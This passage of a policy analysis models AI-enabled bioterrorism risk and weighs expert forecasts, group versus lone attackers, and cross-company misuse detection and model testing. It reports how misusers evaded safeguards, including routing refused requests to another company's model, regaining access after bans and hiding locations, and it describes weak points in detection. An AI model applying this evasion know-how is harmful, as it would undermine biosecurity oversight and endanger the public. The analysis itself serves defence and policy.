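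Righetti chose these attackers because they are among the least able today, which leaves the most room for AI to make a difference. He argues that moderately resourced groups can plausibly do the work already. He suggests treating his result as a lower bound on the total biological risk from AI.

Although the definition includes small groups, the calculation counts people one by one. It has no input for people combining their skills, so it gives a group of five the same chance of success as five people working separately.

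Righetti splits the four quantities into six inputs:

1. The number of people with a given education and enough money. He started from American graduation figures, adjusted them for age, wealth and outdated skills, and scaled them up to the world.
2. The share who could produce a known virus in a laboratory if nobody interfered.
3. The share of those who would also overcome obstacles outside the laboratory, such as detection by the police.
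4. The share of able people who would try in a given year.
5. The chance that a release becomes an epidemic, which he puts at 20%.
6. The number of deaths in such an epidemic, about 2.5 million on average.

The second input depends heavily on persistence. Righetti estimates that of the people who put in a month of work, 32% would continue for three months and 8% for a year. Forecasters he surveyed thought a science graduate's chance of success would rise from 0.8% after three months to 7% after twelve. Most successes would therefore come from the few who persist, and AI would have to speed up the work greatly to help those who give up early. Accomplices might also shorten the work by dividing it, or keep one another from giving up, but the model has no input for either effect.

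For his main AI scenario, Righetti imagines two test results. In one, AI enables an extra 10% of science graduates to complete a full laboratory procedure within three months. In the other, graduates using AI write attack plans that judges score 7 out of 9 on RAND's scale. No trial described so far has found either result, although those trials used models from 2023 to mid-2025.

The table multiplies Righetti's central values for the first four inputs.

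| | Doctorates in laboratory biology | Science graduates | Other people | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million | |
| **Without the AI advance** | | | | |
| Laboratory success | 20% | 1% | 0.1% | |
| Success outside the laboratory | 67% | 26% | 26% | |
| People able to succeed | 20,100 | 52,000 | 52,000 | 124,100 |
| Attempts per million able people a year | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 | |
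| Expected attacks a year | 0.0060 | 0.0016 | 0.0005 | 0.0081 |
| **With the AI advance** | | | | |
| Laboratory success | 40% | 11% | 1% | |
| Success outside the laboratory | 67% | 26% | 26% | |
| People able to succeed | 40,200 | 572,000 | 520,000 | 1.13 million |
| Attempts per million able people a year | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.02 | |
| Expected attacks a year | 0.0121 | 0.0343 | 0.0104 | 0.0568 |

Multiplying the totals by the 20% chance of an epidemic gives an annual epidemic probability of about 0.16% without the AI advance and 1.1% with it. Righetti also ran simulations that varied each input and got 0.15% and 1.05%. His estimate of annual deaths rises from 2,000 to 14,000, and he values the extra 12,000 deaths at about $100 billion.

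The number of able people grows about ninefold in the table and elevenfold in the simulations, but the risk grows only sevenfold. This is because most of the newly able people have less training, and Righetti thinks such people are less likely to try. People with doctorates account for about three-quarters of expected attacks before the AI advance and about a fifth after it.

Righetti leaves the chance of success outside the laboratory at 26% because he assumes that AI's help with planning would be offset by the people who get through the laboratory stage being less exceptional than before. This may be reasonable, but it means that the results of a planning test like RAND's do not separately affect the headline figure.

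### How uncertain the result is

Righetti's 90% interval for the annual probability runs from 0.02% to 1.4% without the AI advance and from 0.15% to 12.75% with it. The ranges overlap, and the top of the second is 85 times the bottom.

How often people try is the least certain input. Righetti found about two cases in thirty years where science graduates might have chosen an epidemic weapon if one had been within reach, which suggests 0.01 attempts per million people a year. Using the rate of known plots against American presidents as a proxy gives 0.1. Public records also miss attempts. Some specialists told Righetti that the true number of attempts involving one agent in the United States was more than 30 times the public count.

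This uncertainty matters more when other inputs also change. Righetti calculated that annual deaths would be below 10,000 if only science graduates' laboratory success rate rose to 10%, and below 33,000 if only their attempts rose to one per million. If both rose, deaths would exceed 100,000.

The death estimates may also be too low if they are read as averages. Multiplying 1.05% by 2.5 million gives about 26,000 deaths a year, almost twice Righetti's 14,000. His figure appears to be the median of his simulations, and a few extremely deadly outcomes can raise the average well above the median. A decision-maker weighing costs against benefits would normally want the average.

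Six specialists and five forecasters with strong records reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. Righetti describes their medians as similar to his, which is true relative to the width of the intervals. But they had read his reasoning first, which could have drawn their answers towards his. They also differed from him on how much AI adds. The median specialist estimated 5,000 annual deaths without the AI advance and 7,000 with it, a difference of 2,000 compared with Righetti's 12,000. A decision about safeguards depends more on that difference than on either total.

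### The Forecasting Research Institute's surveys

Much of the expert opinion in Righetti's inputs comes from a 2025 survey of 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median specialist put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test.

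These figures are not an independent check on Righetti's, since he used the same survey. They also measure something different, because the Institute asked about a higher death toll and did not limit the question to lone actors. The forecasts therefore include groups, but they do not show how much of the risk respondents attributed to groups.

Some of the answers are hard to reconcile. The median specialist put the risk at 1.5% if AI scored well on a written test, but at only 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to produce a living virus, which should be much more alarming. The respondents may have taken the test score as a sign of other advances, or may not have compared the two questions.

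Most respondents expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but the Institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. If the conditional forecast was right, estimates should then have moved towards 1.5%. However, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports a later survey of 77 people by Parry, Williams and colleagues, in which the median forecast for 2028 was again 0.3% for an outbreak that killed at least 100,000 people or caused $1 trillion in damage. The surveys had different respondents, so this does not show that anyone changed their mind, but it is a reason not to read 1.5% as the current risk.

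The later survey also tested forecasters' accuracy. Before Hong and colleagues announced the outcome of their laboratory trial, the median respondent predicted that 27% of novices with AI would complete the core tasks, but only 5.2% did. Virologists were the least accurate group, with a median prediction of 40%. After learning the result, respondents lowered their median estimate of outbreak risk from 0.3% to 0.2%.

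Parry and colleagues then asked about a hypothetical repeat in which 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it. Respondents raised their forecast of the risk to 0.7%, roughly double, in response to a fivefold difference in success rates. That is broadly what the multiplication implies if many of the people who might cause an outbreak are not novices. The researchers' definition also includes laboratory accidents, and helping novice attackers would hardly affect how often those happen.

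Nobody can yet check how accurate the risk forecasts are. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), the report of a specialist workshop, lists calibration against real outcomes as a key unresolved problem. It adds that groups of experts disagree so much that even the human baseline is uncertain.

### Adding groups to the sum

Analysts can cover several types of actor by multiplying the four quantities separately for each type and adding the results. Righetti already does this for three levels of education. To include groups, analysts would add a row for small teams and another for well-funded organisations, counting each group as one actor. They would also need to remove group members from the count of lone actors to avoid counting them twice.

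The new rows need information that single-person trials do not provide. A trial with teams could estimate a group's chance of success, but the number of groups and how often they try would have to come from police and intelligence records or from expert judgement. The estimate of harm should also vary by attacker. Righetti uses the same death toll for every attacker, but he notes that one kind of attack outside his model could be comparably deadly and would plausibly need a moderately resourced group.

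Righetti lists three categories of larger group, ranging from organisations with $1 million to $100 million and up to tens of relevant doctorates to world-class teams with up to $10 billion. He doesn't estimate how many exist, but he cites Rose and colleagues (2024), who put the chance of success at up to 5% for novices, 55–75% for highly skilled individuals and 40–50% for "somewhat capable groups". Surprisingly, the groups rank below the highly skilled individuals, even though a group could recruit such a person. The estimate may allow for the difficulty of working together, or the category may include groups with nobody that skilled.

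If a group already has a 45% chance of success, AI can raise that chance to at most about 2.2 times its current level, while a novice's chance could rise many times over. This supports Righetti's decision to focus on individuals, provided that the relative increase is what matters.

Chan and colleagues suggest that states and groups with similar resources may receive less relative uplift from AI because they are already capable, but that even modest improvements could matter more in absolute terms. Such groups can combine AI with specialist staff, private data and advanced facilities. The argument is plausible, but Chan and colleagues offer no data for it.

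### Relative and absolute gains

An example with invented numbers shows how both parts of this claim can be true. Suppose a project needs four skills, and each person has each skill with probability 0.2, independently of the others. A lone actor has all four with probability 0.2^4, or 0.0016.

In a group of five, the chance that nobody has a particular skill is 0.8^5, or about 0.33. The chance that somebody has it is therefore about 0.67, and the chance that the group has all four skills is 0.67^4, or about 0.20. Now suppose AI raises each person's chance of having each skill from 0.2 to 0.3.

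| | Lone actor | Group of five |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of covering all skills without AI | 0.0016 | 0.20 |
| Chance with AI | 0.0081 | 0.48 |
| Relative gain | About 5 times | About 2.3 times |
| Absolute gain | 0.0065 | 0.27 |
| Absolute gain after a 10% chance of exposure per member | 0.0059 | 0.16 |

The lone actor gains more in relative terms, but the group's absolute gain is about 42 times as large. The last row accounts for the chance that any member exposes the plan. A lone actor avoids exposure 90% of the time and a group of five only 59%, which reduces the group's absolute gain to about 28 times the lone actor's.

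AI would thus add the same total risk through lone actors as through groups if there were about 28 lone actors for every group of five. About 85% of the people involved would then be working alone. If the ratio of lone actors to groups were higher, lone actors would account for most of the added risk; if it were lower, groups would. In this example, the main source of added risk therefore depends on the number of actors of each type, which a test of AI ability cannot measure.

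Existing records suggest a ratio far below 28. Righetti cites a database of 130 attempts by non-state actors to obtain biological weapons. Individuals made 48 of these, which leaves 82 by groups and possibly by attackers of unknown type. For the ratio to reach 28, where the two sides balance, the true number of lone attempts would have to be almost 50 times the recorded number, even if no group attempts are missing. This is possible, given what specialists told Righetti about unrecorded cases. Most of the recorded attempts also had nothing to do with epidemics, so the ratio for the attacks in his model could be quite different.

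The claim about absolute gains fails for groups that are already almost certain to succeed. If each person had each skill with probability 0.8, and AI raised this to 0.9, a lone actor's chance of success would rise from 0.41 to 0.66. The group's chance would barely change because it was already above 0.99. For a state programme in that position, AI could increase the total risk mainly by making an attack more harmful or more likely to happen.

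### What the example leaves out

The ratio of 28 depends on assumptions that real groups would not meet. The next table shows how much it varies when one assumption changes at a time.

| Assumption | Lone actors per group at which the added risk is equal |
|---|---|
| Original example | 28 |
| Recorded one-year arrest rates replace the 10% exposure | 26 |
| Skills are rarer, and AI raises each chance from 0.05 to 0.10 | 178 |
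| Half of the members' skills are of use to the group | 7 |
| Each person has either all four skills or none | 1 |
| The group has recruited people to cover every skill | 0 |

The arrest rates come from Smith and colleagues (2015), whom Righetti cites. They found that 80% of lone terrorists and 50% of terrorist groups were arrested more than a year after their first preparations. Using these rates hardly changes the result, so the invented 10% is not the main weakness.

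The assumption that skills are independent matters much more. Someone trained in one laboratory technique has usually learned others, and someone without training often has none of them. In the extreme case where each person has either all four skills or none, a lone actor's chance without AI is 0.2 instead of 0.0016. A group of five then benefits mainly from having five chances to include an expert, and AI adds about as much risk per lone actor as per group.

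Real groups do not recruit at random either. A leader who understands the project would look for people with the missing skills, and if the group has found them all, AI adds nothing to its chance of success in this example. But groups also form among friends, relatives and fellow believers, whose skills may overlap.

Pooling skills also has drawbacks, as the history of secret programmes shows. If each member's skill has only a 50% chance of being useful to the group, the ratio drops from 28 to 7.

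The recorded attempts also fit the example badly. In the example, the group without AI is about 128 times as likely to succeed as the lone actor without AI. In the database, individuals obtained a biological weapon in 10 of 48 attempts (21%), and the other attempts succeeded in 16 of 82 cases (20%). These rates may be so close partly because lone failures often go unrecorded and because the database counts agents of very different difficulty. Across chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together, individuals succeeded 26% of the time and the others 48%, a clear advantage but less than twofold.

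Multiplying the success rates for each stage of the risk chain can similarly understate the risk, because people who succeed at one stage are more likely to succeed at the next. Suppose 10% of people pass a laboratory stage and 10% pass an operational stage. If success at one were unrelated to success at the other, 1% would pass both. But people who pass the laboratory stage are likely to be unusually able and persistent. If half of them also pass the operational stage, 5% pass both, and multiplying the results of separate tests would understate that rate by a factor of five.

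Righetti raised his estimate of operational success for this reason. He gives the adjusted figure for science graduates as 50% in his text but uses 26% or 33% in his tables, so it is unclear how large the adjustment is in the final result. The same adjustment should apply to groups, perhaps more strongly, because how well a team's members work together on the plan probably predicts how well they would work together in the laboratory.

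### Attackers who adapt

All these calculations assign fixed probabilities to attackers, as if attackers were machine parts that fail at a known rate. The US Department of Homeland Security's 2006 bioterrorism risk assessment similarly used an event tree, a diagram that breaks an attack into steps and assigns a probability to each branch, including the branches that represent terrorists' choices.

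In 2008 a National Research Council committee criticised this method in *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*, mainly because terrorists choose among the branches according to their goals and what they know about the defences. A probability estimated before a new defence is in place may therefore be wrong afterwards. The committee advised the department not to base decisions on the assessment until it had corrected this and other faults.

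An estimate that assumes attackers won't change routes can overstate a safeguard's benefit. Suppose attackers divide evenly between two routes, each of which succeeds 10% of the time, and a new safeguard lowers success on the first route to 2%. If no one changes routes, average success falls from 10% to 6%, so the safeguard seems to remove 40% of the risk. If 60% of the attackers on the first route notice the safeguard and switch, average success falls only to 8.4%. If they all switch, it stays at 10%.

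Switching is a practical concern where several companies offer similar models, as the discussion of marginal risk showed. It also affects how to read the Forecasting Research Institute's most encouraging finding. The median specialist thought that safeguards on AI models, together with mandatory screening by suppliers of synthetic genetic material, would cut the risk from 1.25% to 0.4%. Respondents were asked to assume that the most advanced models would be closed-weight. Capable open-weight models now exist, so attackers have an alternative that this scenario excluded.

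Attackers can also change how they organise. If AI makes it easier to work alone, some people who would have looked for accomplices may act alone instead. If it helps groups more, some who would have given up may join one. Either way, the numbers of lone actors and groups change along with their chances of success, so an analyst who holds those numbers fixed will misjudge the total risk. Righetti roughly allows for adaptation by doubling the attempt rate of people without doctorates in his AI scenario, but he chose the factor of two by judgement.

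*Adversarial Risk Analysis* (Ríos Insua, Ríos and Banks, 2009) offers a more systematic way to handle such choices. The analyst works on behalf of the defender and models what the attacker wants, which options they have, and how likely they think each option is to succeed. Because the defender does not know these things, the analyst gives each a range of possible values and works out what the attacker would choose for many combinations. The share of combinations that lead to a given choice becomes the probability of that choice. In the two-route example, the 60% who switch would be a result of the analysis instead of an assumption.

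Adversarial risk analysis allows the defender to be unsure of the attacker's aims and options, and it can also represent an attacker who makes mistakes. When a safeguard changes, the analyst can recalculate the attacker's choices without asking experts for new probabilities. Standard game theory often assumes that each side knows the other's aims and options, which would be hard to defend for a hidden group.

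But the method needs at least as much information as the one it would replace. Analysts would have to estimate how attackers value different outcomes, how much they fear arrest, which AI systems they can use and what they believe about the safeguards. An attacker may also try to predict the defender, who is trying to predict the attacker, and the analyst has to decide how many rounds of this to model. Ríos Insua and colleagues illustrate their ideas mainly with examples from business, where past behaviour is easier to observe than in bioterrorism.

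Estimating the risk from a group is harder than estimating the risk from an individual, because a group may not decide as one person would. An analyst who modelled Aum Shinrikyo as a single well-informed planner would have overestimated its judgement, since its leader, Shoko Asahara, relied on exaggerated reports from his subordinates. The analyst would have needed to know who made the decisions and what others told them.

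## Detecting related activity across companies and suppliers

An attacker may respond to a new safeguard by moving to another company's product, where the first company can no longer see them. A company's tests of its own safeguards do not cover this. Suppose evaluators send a model 1,000 dangerous biology requests and its classifier blocks 990. This result applies to requests that reach this company and are recognisably dangerous by themselves. It is little evidence of whether the classifier would block a request that looks like ordinary research to anyone who does not know what the same person asked another company's model or ordered from a supplier.

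Even a company that knew everything about one account could miss a project shared by several people, because each person's questions might fit their job. To recognise the project, someone would have to know that the accounts are connected.

### Five cases at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes the scientists whom CBS News reported the company had blocked. In all five cases, researchers concealed their location and used Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. Three cases involved viruses and two involved toxins, and all the work had possible peaceful uses. Anthropic does not name the countries or institutions, and it does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm.

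The first case began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research was worrying but could also have contributed to medicine. Anthropic investigated further because the application appeared to come from civilian researchers but placed the work at a military institute, two details that would have meant little separately.

The investigation led to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to AI models. Its developer had arranged for another company's model to answer requests that Claude would refuse. A test of Anthropic's classifier would count each refusal as a success, regardless of how the other model responded. Anthropic banned the accounts and told the affected AI companies and government authorities what it had found, but the operator regained access within days.

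In another case, a single account served more than a dozen unrelated customers. One of them used Claude Opus 5 to draft an entire grant application in about an hour. The classifiers also let most of the toxin research through. Anthropic had designed them to keep novices away from known weapons, and these were trained researchers working on new compounds.

Outsiders cannot check most of this, because Anthropic is describing its own customers and has left out identifying details. The cases are still good evidence that one account can represent many people and that a refusal may not end a project, since neither point depends on what the scientists intended. They are much weaker evidence about weapons programmes. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

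### RAND's layered strategy

*Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* (RAND, August 2026) treats detection across organisations as essential. It focuses on attacks at least ten times the scale of COVID-19. RAND's researchers assessed what different types of attacker could do at each stage of the risk chain before an attack, and where safeguards would slow them down.

A lone individual with little money or expertise may fail if safeguards cut off key materials and information. A well-funded group or a state programme can often work around such barriers. Homeland Security News Wire notes in a summary that these attackers might be "immune to access controls". RAND therefore wants to discourage them by raising the cost of an attack or the chance of getting caught. A small group with ordinary means falls between the two, because its members can cover for one another's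 missing skills but cannot replace blocked supplies as a state could.

RAND recommends nine measures:

- Three restrict access to dangerous information and AI tools. They include safeguards for open-source models and managed access to sensitive systems.
- One expands the screening of products and customers by suppliers of biological precursors.
- Three aim to deter attacks through early warning, attribution (working out who was responsible) and a rapid response to outbreaks.
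- Two detect misuse, by monitoring the use of AI models in real time and by sharing warning signs among companies, agencies and governments.

The last of these depends on aggregate signals, patterns of concern that appear only when someone views records from several companies or suppliers together. If a threat actor uses several models and suppliers, each organisation may see only ambiguous evidence. RAND concludes that finding the wider pattern requires shared infrastructure that no company, agency or country can build alone. The case for sharing is strongest for capable groups, because access controls are least likely to stop them. Sharing also supports deterrence, because groups have more to fear if organisations compare records.

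RAND and Helena, an organisation that works on global problems, held two workshops in Washington on how to put such measures into practice. *Building Resilience Against Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Threats* (Attal-Juncqua, Tarangelo and colleagues, 2026) reports on the first, where 22 participants spent two days in January developing measures in small teams. They identified what each measure depended on, how it might fail and what trade-offs it involved. In May, 15 policy specialists tried to turn the results into plans with resources, responsible organisations and ways to measure success. RAND reports that they found dependencies, trade-offs and coordination problems that someone would have to resolve for each measure to succeed.

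A company can monitor its own model without help, but before it can share a warning it needs a recipient, an agreed definition of what to report and legal permission to report it. RAND expects some measures to take years and several to lose their effect if the United States acts alone. It argues for starting early, because waiting until the danger is undeniable would leave a gap in protection.

### How much three warning signs reveal

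The value of an aggregate signal depends on how rare accounts of concern are and how well each warning sign distinguishes them from other accounts. Suppose one account in a million is of concern, and each of three warning signs is 20 times as likely to appear for such an account as for any other. If the signs are independent, each multiplies the odds by 20. One sign raises the odds from 1 in a million to about 1 in 50,000. All three multiply the odds by 8,000, so the chance that the account is of concern is about 1 in 126.

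The table applies this to 100 million accounts, of which 100 are of concern. Each sign appears in 80% of the accounts of concern and 4% of the others.

| Signs required | Accounts of concern flagged | Innocent accounts flagged | Chance that a flagged account is of concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| One particular sign | 80 | 4 million | 1 in 50,000 |
| Two particular signs | 64 | 160,000 | 1 in 2,500 |
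| All three signs | 51 | 6,400 | 1 in 126 |

Requiring all three signs removes more than 99% of the false alarms, but the system still flags about 125 innocent accounts for each account of concern. It also misses 49 of the 100 accounts of concern, because they lack at least one sign. Requiring a fourth independent sign would raise the chance that a flagged account is of concern to about 1 in 7, but the system would then find only 41 of the 100.

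If an investigator needs one working day per account and works 220 days a year, reviewing the accounts with all three signs would occupy about 29 people for a year, which a large company or a government could afford. But at 1 in 126, three signs are far from enough to justify banning a customer automatically or reporting them to the police.

In practice, signs are rarely independent. A virologist may ask technical questions, use a biological tool and order genetic material, all for the same legitimate project. Suppose half of the innocent accounts with the first sign also have the second, and half of those have the third, while nothing changes for the accounts of concern. The system would then flag one million innocent accounts, and the chance that a flagged account is of concern would be about 1 in 20,000. Reviewing them all would take more than 4,500 people a full year. The most useful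 sign to add is therefore one that legitimate researchers do not usually show, even if it is weaker by itself.

Looking for groups increases false alarms further. If the original signs are independent, about 6 in 100,000 innocent accounts show all three. If an analyst pools three innocent colleagues and counts a sign when any of them shows it, about 150 in 100,000 such trios show all three. Some pooling is necessary to find a group that divides its work, but the same three signs are then much weaker evidence. Investigators would need a good reason to link people before combining their records.

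### Existing channels for sharing

AI developers share information with each other mainly through an agreement that all member companies of the Frontier Model Forum signed in March 2025. According to the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have begun sharing. The sharing covers weaknesses in models, threats to models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Recipients may use the information only for listed safety and security purposes, such as improving safeguards, evaluations and threat detection.

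The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that member companies have used the agreement to exchange collections of known ways to defeat safeguards, and that the Forum has used shared information to develop resources for handling biology prompts with both peaceful and harmful uses. The Forum says this led to concrete improvements at member companies, but this is its assessment of its own programme.

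This helps each company strengthen its own product, but it falls short of what RAND proposes. All six members are AI developers, so the agreement doesn't include suppliers of genetic material. It can cover information about potential threat actors, but it defines threats as attempts to manipulate models or gain unauthorised access to them. A pattern of ordinary-looking use across several companies fits that definition poorly. The Forum plans to include other AI companies and is exploring ways to share information with governments.

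People also disagree about whether to build new infrastructure. RAND wants a centralised system. Meserole (2026), who directs the Forum, told a congressional subcommittee in *Testimony of Chris Meserole* that extending existing channels would be faster and more effective than creating new institutions. He was speaking mainly about cybersecurity, where established bodies already exchange threat information. He is probably right about AI developers, who have a working agreement, but there may be no comparable channel to extend between AI developers and biological suppliers.

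Vetted-access programmes provide another kind of information, which can make detection easier. OpenAI's Rosalind Biodefense programme sponsors vetted developers of pandemic-preparedness tools and gives access to government partners, and Anthropic began widening access for vetted life scientists in September 2026, Hindustan Times reports. If vetting cleared 90% of the 6,400 innocent accounts in the example, and no account of concern, the chance that a remaining flagged account was of concern would rise from under 1% to about 7%. Avoiding clearing any account of concern would be hard. Bruce Ivins, whom the FBI held responsible for the 2001 anthrax letters, would probably have passed a check of his employer and qualifications.

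In October 2026, the British government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money. According to the government's description, reproduced in the St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million in computing, model credits, access and technical support. The lab will first work on detecting emerging biological threats earlier and developing vaccines and treatments faster, which correspond to the early warning and outbreak response in RAND's strategy. The announcement does not give the lab the job of comparing AI companies' records of suspicious use, so it would not fill the gap that RAND describes. However, an independent organisation that works with several rival developers might be a reasonable place to start.

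### Audit trails for biological tools

A supplier who receives an order for a genetic sequence can examine the sequence but usually cannot tell how or why someone designed it. Existing documentation of the design process differs between tools, and people can alter it. *Verifiable Audit Trails for AI-Enabled Biological Design Tools* (Berke, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) proposes a record that would follow a design from one tool to the next.

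Under a proposal for RAND, each tool would record entries in a standard format in a log that people can add to but not rewrite. The tool would sign each entry with a key tied to the computer's hardware. Each entry would also contain a code calculated from the entry before it. If someone later changed an entry, the code in the next one would no longer match, making the change visible.

Such a log could help suppliers and investigators connect activity that now leaves separate records. They could use it to confirm that nobody had changed a design's history, but not to establish that the designer's purpose was peaceful. It would cover only tools whose developers took part. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development* (2026) also includes audit logs before DNA synthesis among its favoured measures.

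Berke and colleagues think the technology is mature and the harder problems are institutional. Nobody has the authority to run the shared system, the requirement would burden some researchers more than others, and few institutions have the staff to review the records. They recommend designing the governance before investing further in the technology, and testing the idea through voluntary submissions to suppliers. Their concern about staff matches the worked example, where even a good system produces thousands of cases for people to examine.

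### Privacy and the burden on researchers

Combining signs requires comparing customer lists, and most people on those lists have done nothing wrong. In the example, four million innocent accounts show the first sign. If a company sent every account that shows it to a supplier for comparison, it would expose those four million people on the basis of a sign that is wrong 49,999 times out of 50,000.

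Anthropic argues that companies cannot identify misuse without keeping at least basic records. Its first case supports this, since investigators could judge the grant application only because they could see both its content and the institution. But keeping records for a company's own investigations is easier to justify than routinely sharing them with others. Cryptographic methods can reduce how much customer data is exposed by letting two organisations find their shared customers without revealing the rest of their lists. The organisations would still need a reliable way to tell that two accounts belong to the same person, which requires collecting identifying information.

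A more cautious policy would let companies share information only after their own investigation had found serious grounds for concern, much as Anthropic did. This would protect the privacy of far more people, but it would miss the cases for which RAND wants aggregate signals, where no single company has enough evidence to investigate. A pilot could measure how many more cases wider sharing finds and how many innocent people it exposes.

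Overly broad classifiers already block legitimate research, although Hindustan Times reports that an update in August 2026 cut false blocks on Claude Fable 5 by about 85%. Suppliers' checks and audit requirements would further burden researchers, and a small laboratory without compliance staff would find them harder to meet than a large company would.

Steph Guerra, lead author of RAND's strategy, proposes limiting the strictest controls to the data most open to misuse. In Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), she supports large public projects to produce biological data, with tiers of access so that legitimate scientists can use the most sensitive datasets. This would spare most researchers the strictest controls, but someone must still decide who counts as legitimate. A university or government address is not enough to prove legitimacy, since Anthropic's cases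 involved working scientists, one of them in what the company called a credible institutional setting.

### Competition law and liability

Competition law restricts what rival companies may tell one another, because they could use information about customers or products to divide a market. A joint decision to refuse a customer could raise similar concerns. Meserole asked for clear guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export-control law. The Frontier Model Forum has responded by keeping its agreement narrow, and it worked with its members' experts and lawyers for about a year to define the scope. The agreement shows that competitors can exchange technical information about threats within legal limits. It provides less evidence that they can share customer records, which are more sensitive both commercially and personally.

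Companies may also fear that sharing a warning will expose them to liability. A customer might sue over a false accusation, or a regulator might treat the warning as proof that the company knew of a danger and acted too late. The Forum warns that the value of sharing "erodes quickly" if participants fear penalties or legal liability. It wants clearer legal protection and recommends that voluntary sharing not automatically trigger a duty to report to the government.

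There is a good case for protecting a company that shares an uncertain warning in good faith, since almost all such warnings will be wrong. It would be harder to defend protecting a company that failed to act on strong evidence. The Forum's members would benefit from limits on reporting duties, which is a reason to have legislators decide what the protection covers. The Forum does support separate, precisely defined reporting of serious incidents, so it does not want governments to rely only on what companies choose to tell them.

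### Models that leave no record

None of this sharing covers open-weight models that people run on their own computers. Meserole points out that a developer can train a model on the answers of a more capable one, which transfers abilities but not safeguards. If the developer then releases the new model openly, anyone can use it without being monitored. Specialised biological tools create a similar gap. War on the Rocks notes that the most important AI tools for biological design are specialised ones, which cost far less to develop than the leading companies' chatbots.

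In the worked example, losing one of the three signs lowers the chance that a flagged account is of concern from 1 in 126 to 1 in 2,500. Monitoring by AI companies would then be least useful against a group that can run its own models, and RAND expects the same kind of group to get around access controls.

RAND proposes looking for physical signs as well as digital ones. A group that designs something on its own computers still needs supplies, and War on the Rocks considers orders for synthetic DNA the clearest point to intervene, because most other laboratory supplies have routine uses. Each supplier sees only its own orders, so this check works better if suppliers can compare records. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have signed an open letter asking the United States to require screening and record-keeping for synthetic DNA, but Hindustan Times reports that no such law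 has passed.

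## How to test an AI system against a coordinated group

Screening and monitoring catch projects that have already begun, but a developer has to choose safeguards before it releases a model. To choose them with groups in mind, it would need results from teams as well as individuals, each with and without AI. Such a test depends on choices that evaluators can easily leave unstated. Before recruiting anyone, they should write down:

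- which threat actor the participants stand in for, and which result would change the developer's decision
- how many people make up a team, how they came together and how they may communicate
- which models and tools each arm may use, in which versions, and whether the safeguards are on
- what participants without AI may use instead
- the task, the time limit, the payment and the scoring rules

The test measures what the model can do if its safeguards are off, or what an ordinary customer could get from it if they are on.

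### Describing the group

The taxonomy that Zhang proposes gives evaluators a standard way to describe the threat actor. It has six attributes:

- **Technical sophistication** is skill with AI models, from typing prompts to changing a model's parameters and beyond.
- **Prior knowledge** is expertise in the harmful field that a person has without AI.
- **Organisational capacity** is the structure of the network of people.
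- **Infrastructure** is the physical and digital equipment they can already use, from public resources to large dedicated facilities.
- **Money** is what they can spend on anything else, from under $1,000 to over $10 million.
- **Time** runs from less than a day to more than six months, including preparation.

Infrastructure has four tiers and the other five attributes have five each, which makes 12,500 possible profiles. Evaluators can test only a few, so they need to explain their choice. The tiers of organisational capacity matter most for groups.

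| Tier | Number of people | Structure |
|---|---|---|
| Siloed | One, or a cluster of two to four | Everyone does every job |
| Group | About 4 to 12 | Informal leadership, no division of roles |
| Specialised | 12 to 30 | Defined roles and a few coordinators |
| Structured | 30 to 100 | Central command and a formal hierarchy |
| Institutional | 100 or more | Records and training that outlast individual members, and several projects at once |

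Zhang drew these tiers partly from a study of 254 cases of terrorist organisation between 1970 and 2007. Structure increases with size across the tiers, but the small teams that evaluators can afford to test often don't fit this pattern. RAND's three-person planning teams were as small as groups in the lowest tier but had the defined roles of the third. Evaluators should therefore report the number of people and the division of roles separately.

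Evaluators can complete a profile for a harmless project. Suppose a team must find out how temperature and hard water affect the enzyme in a laundry detergent, then write a protocol that another laboratory can repeat.

| Attribute | Sample profile | Effect on the test |
|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Advanced: can link models and tools in a workflow | Every arm gets the same training in AI tools |
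| Prior knowledge | Aware: knows the concepts and can follow a protocol | Participants have taken one university science course |
| Organisational capacity | Three people with defined roles | One plans, one does the laboratory work and one analyses the data |
| Infrastructure | Privileged: has access to a teaching laboratory | Every team has the same equipment |
| Money | Low: $2,000 for supplies | Teams choose what to buy within the budget |
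| Time | Deliberate: three weeks | Several sessions, including time to settle in |

Zhang recommends dividing roles and running several sessions when testing for better-organised attackers, because a single session with one person may understate what an organisation can do. Zhang also warns that participants may spend the early part of a test learning the environment instead of working on the task. Teams need longer for this because their members also have to get used to one another.

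### What developers should report

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks, developed with advice from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The criteria cover the threat a test addresses, how the test was built and graded, how the model's abilities were brought out, the model's results, the comparison with human performance, and how the results were interpreted. Under these criteria, a developer should name the type of actor the test concerns, such as novices or experts, individuals or small groups. It should also give the score that would count as strong evidence for or against a dangerous ability, and state whether it chose that score before running the test.

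The standard includes a sample threat model of a small group of novices. They have about $15,000 and at most an undergraduate degree in a scientific or technical subject, and they are trying to make a known dangerous agent. This is more specific than most company policies, but it omits how the group divides its work, how much time and equipment it has, and how skilled it is with AI. The test in the same example is a set of troubleshooting questions that a model answers by itself. A developer could therefore satisfy the criterion by describing a group without testing one, although it would have to disclose any major limits on the test's relevance.

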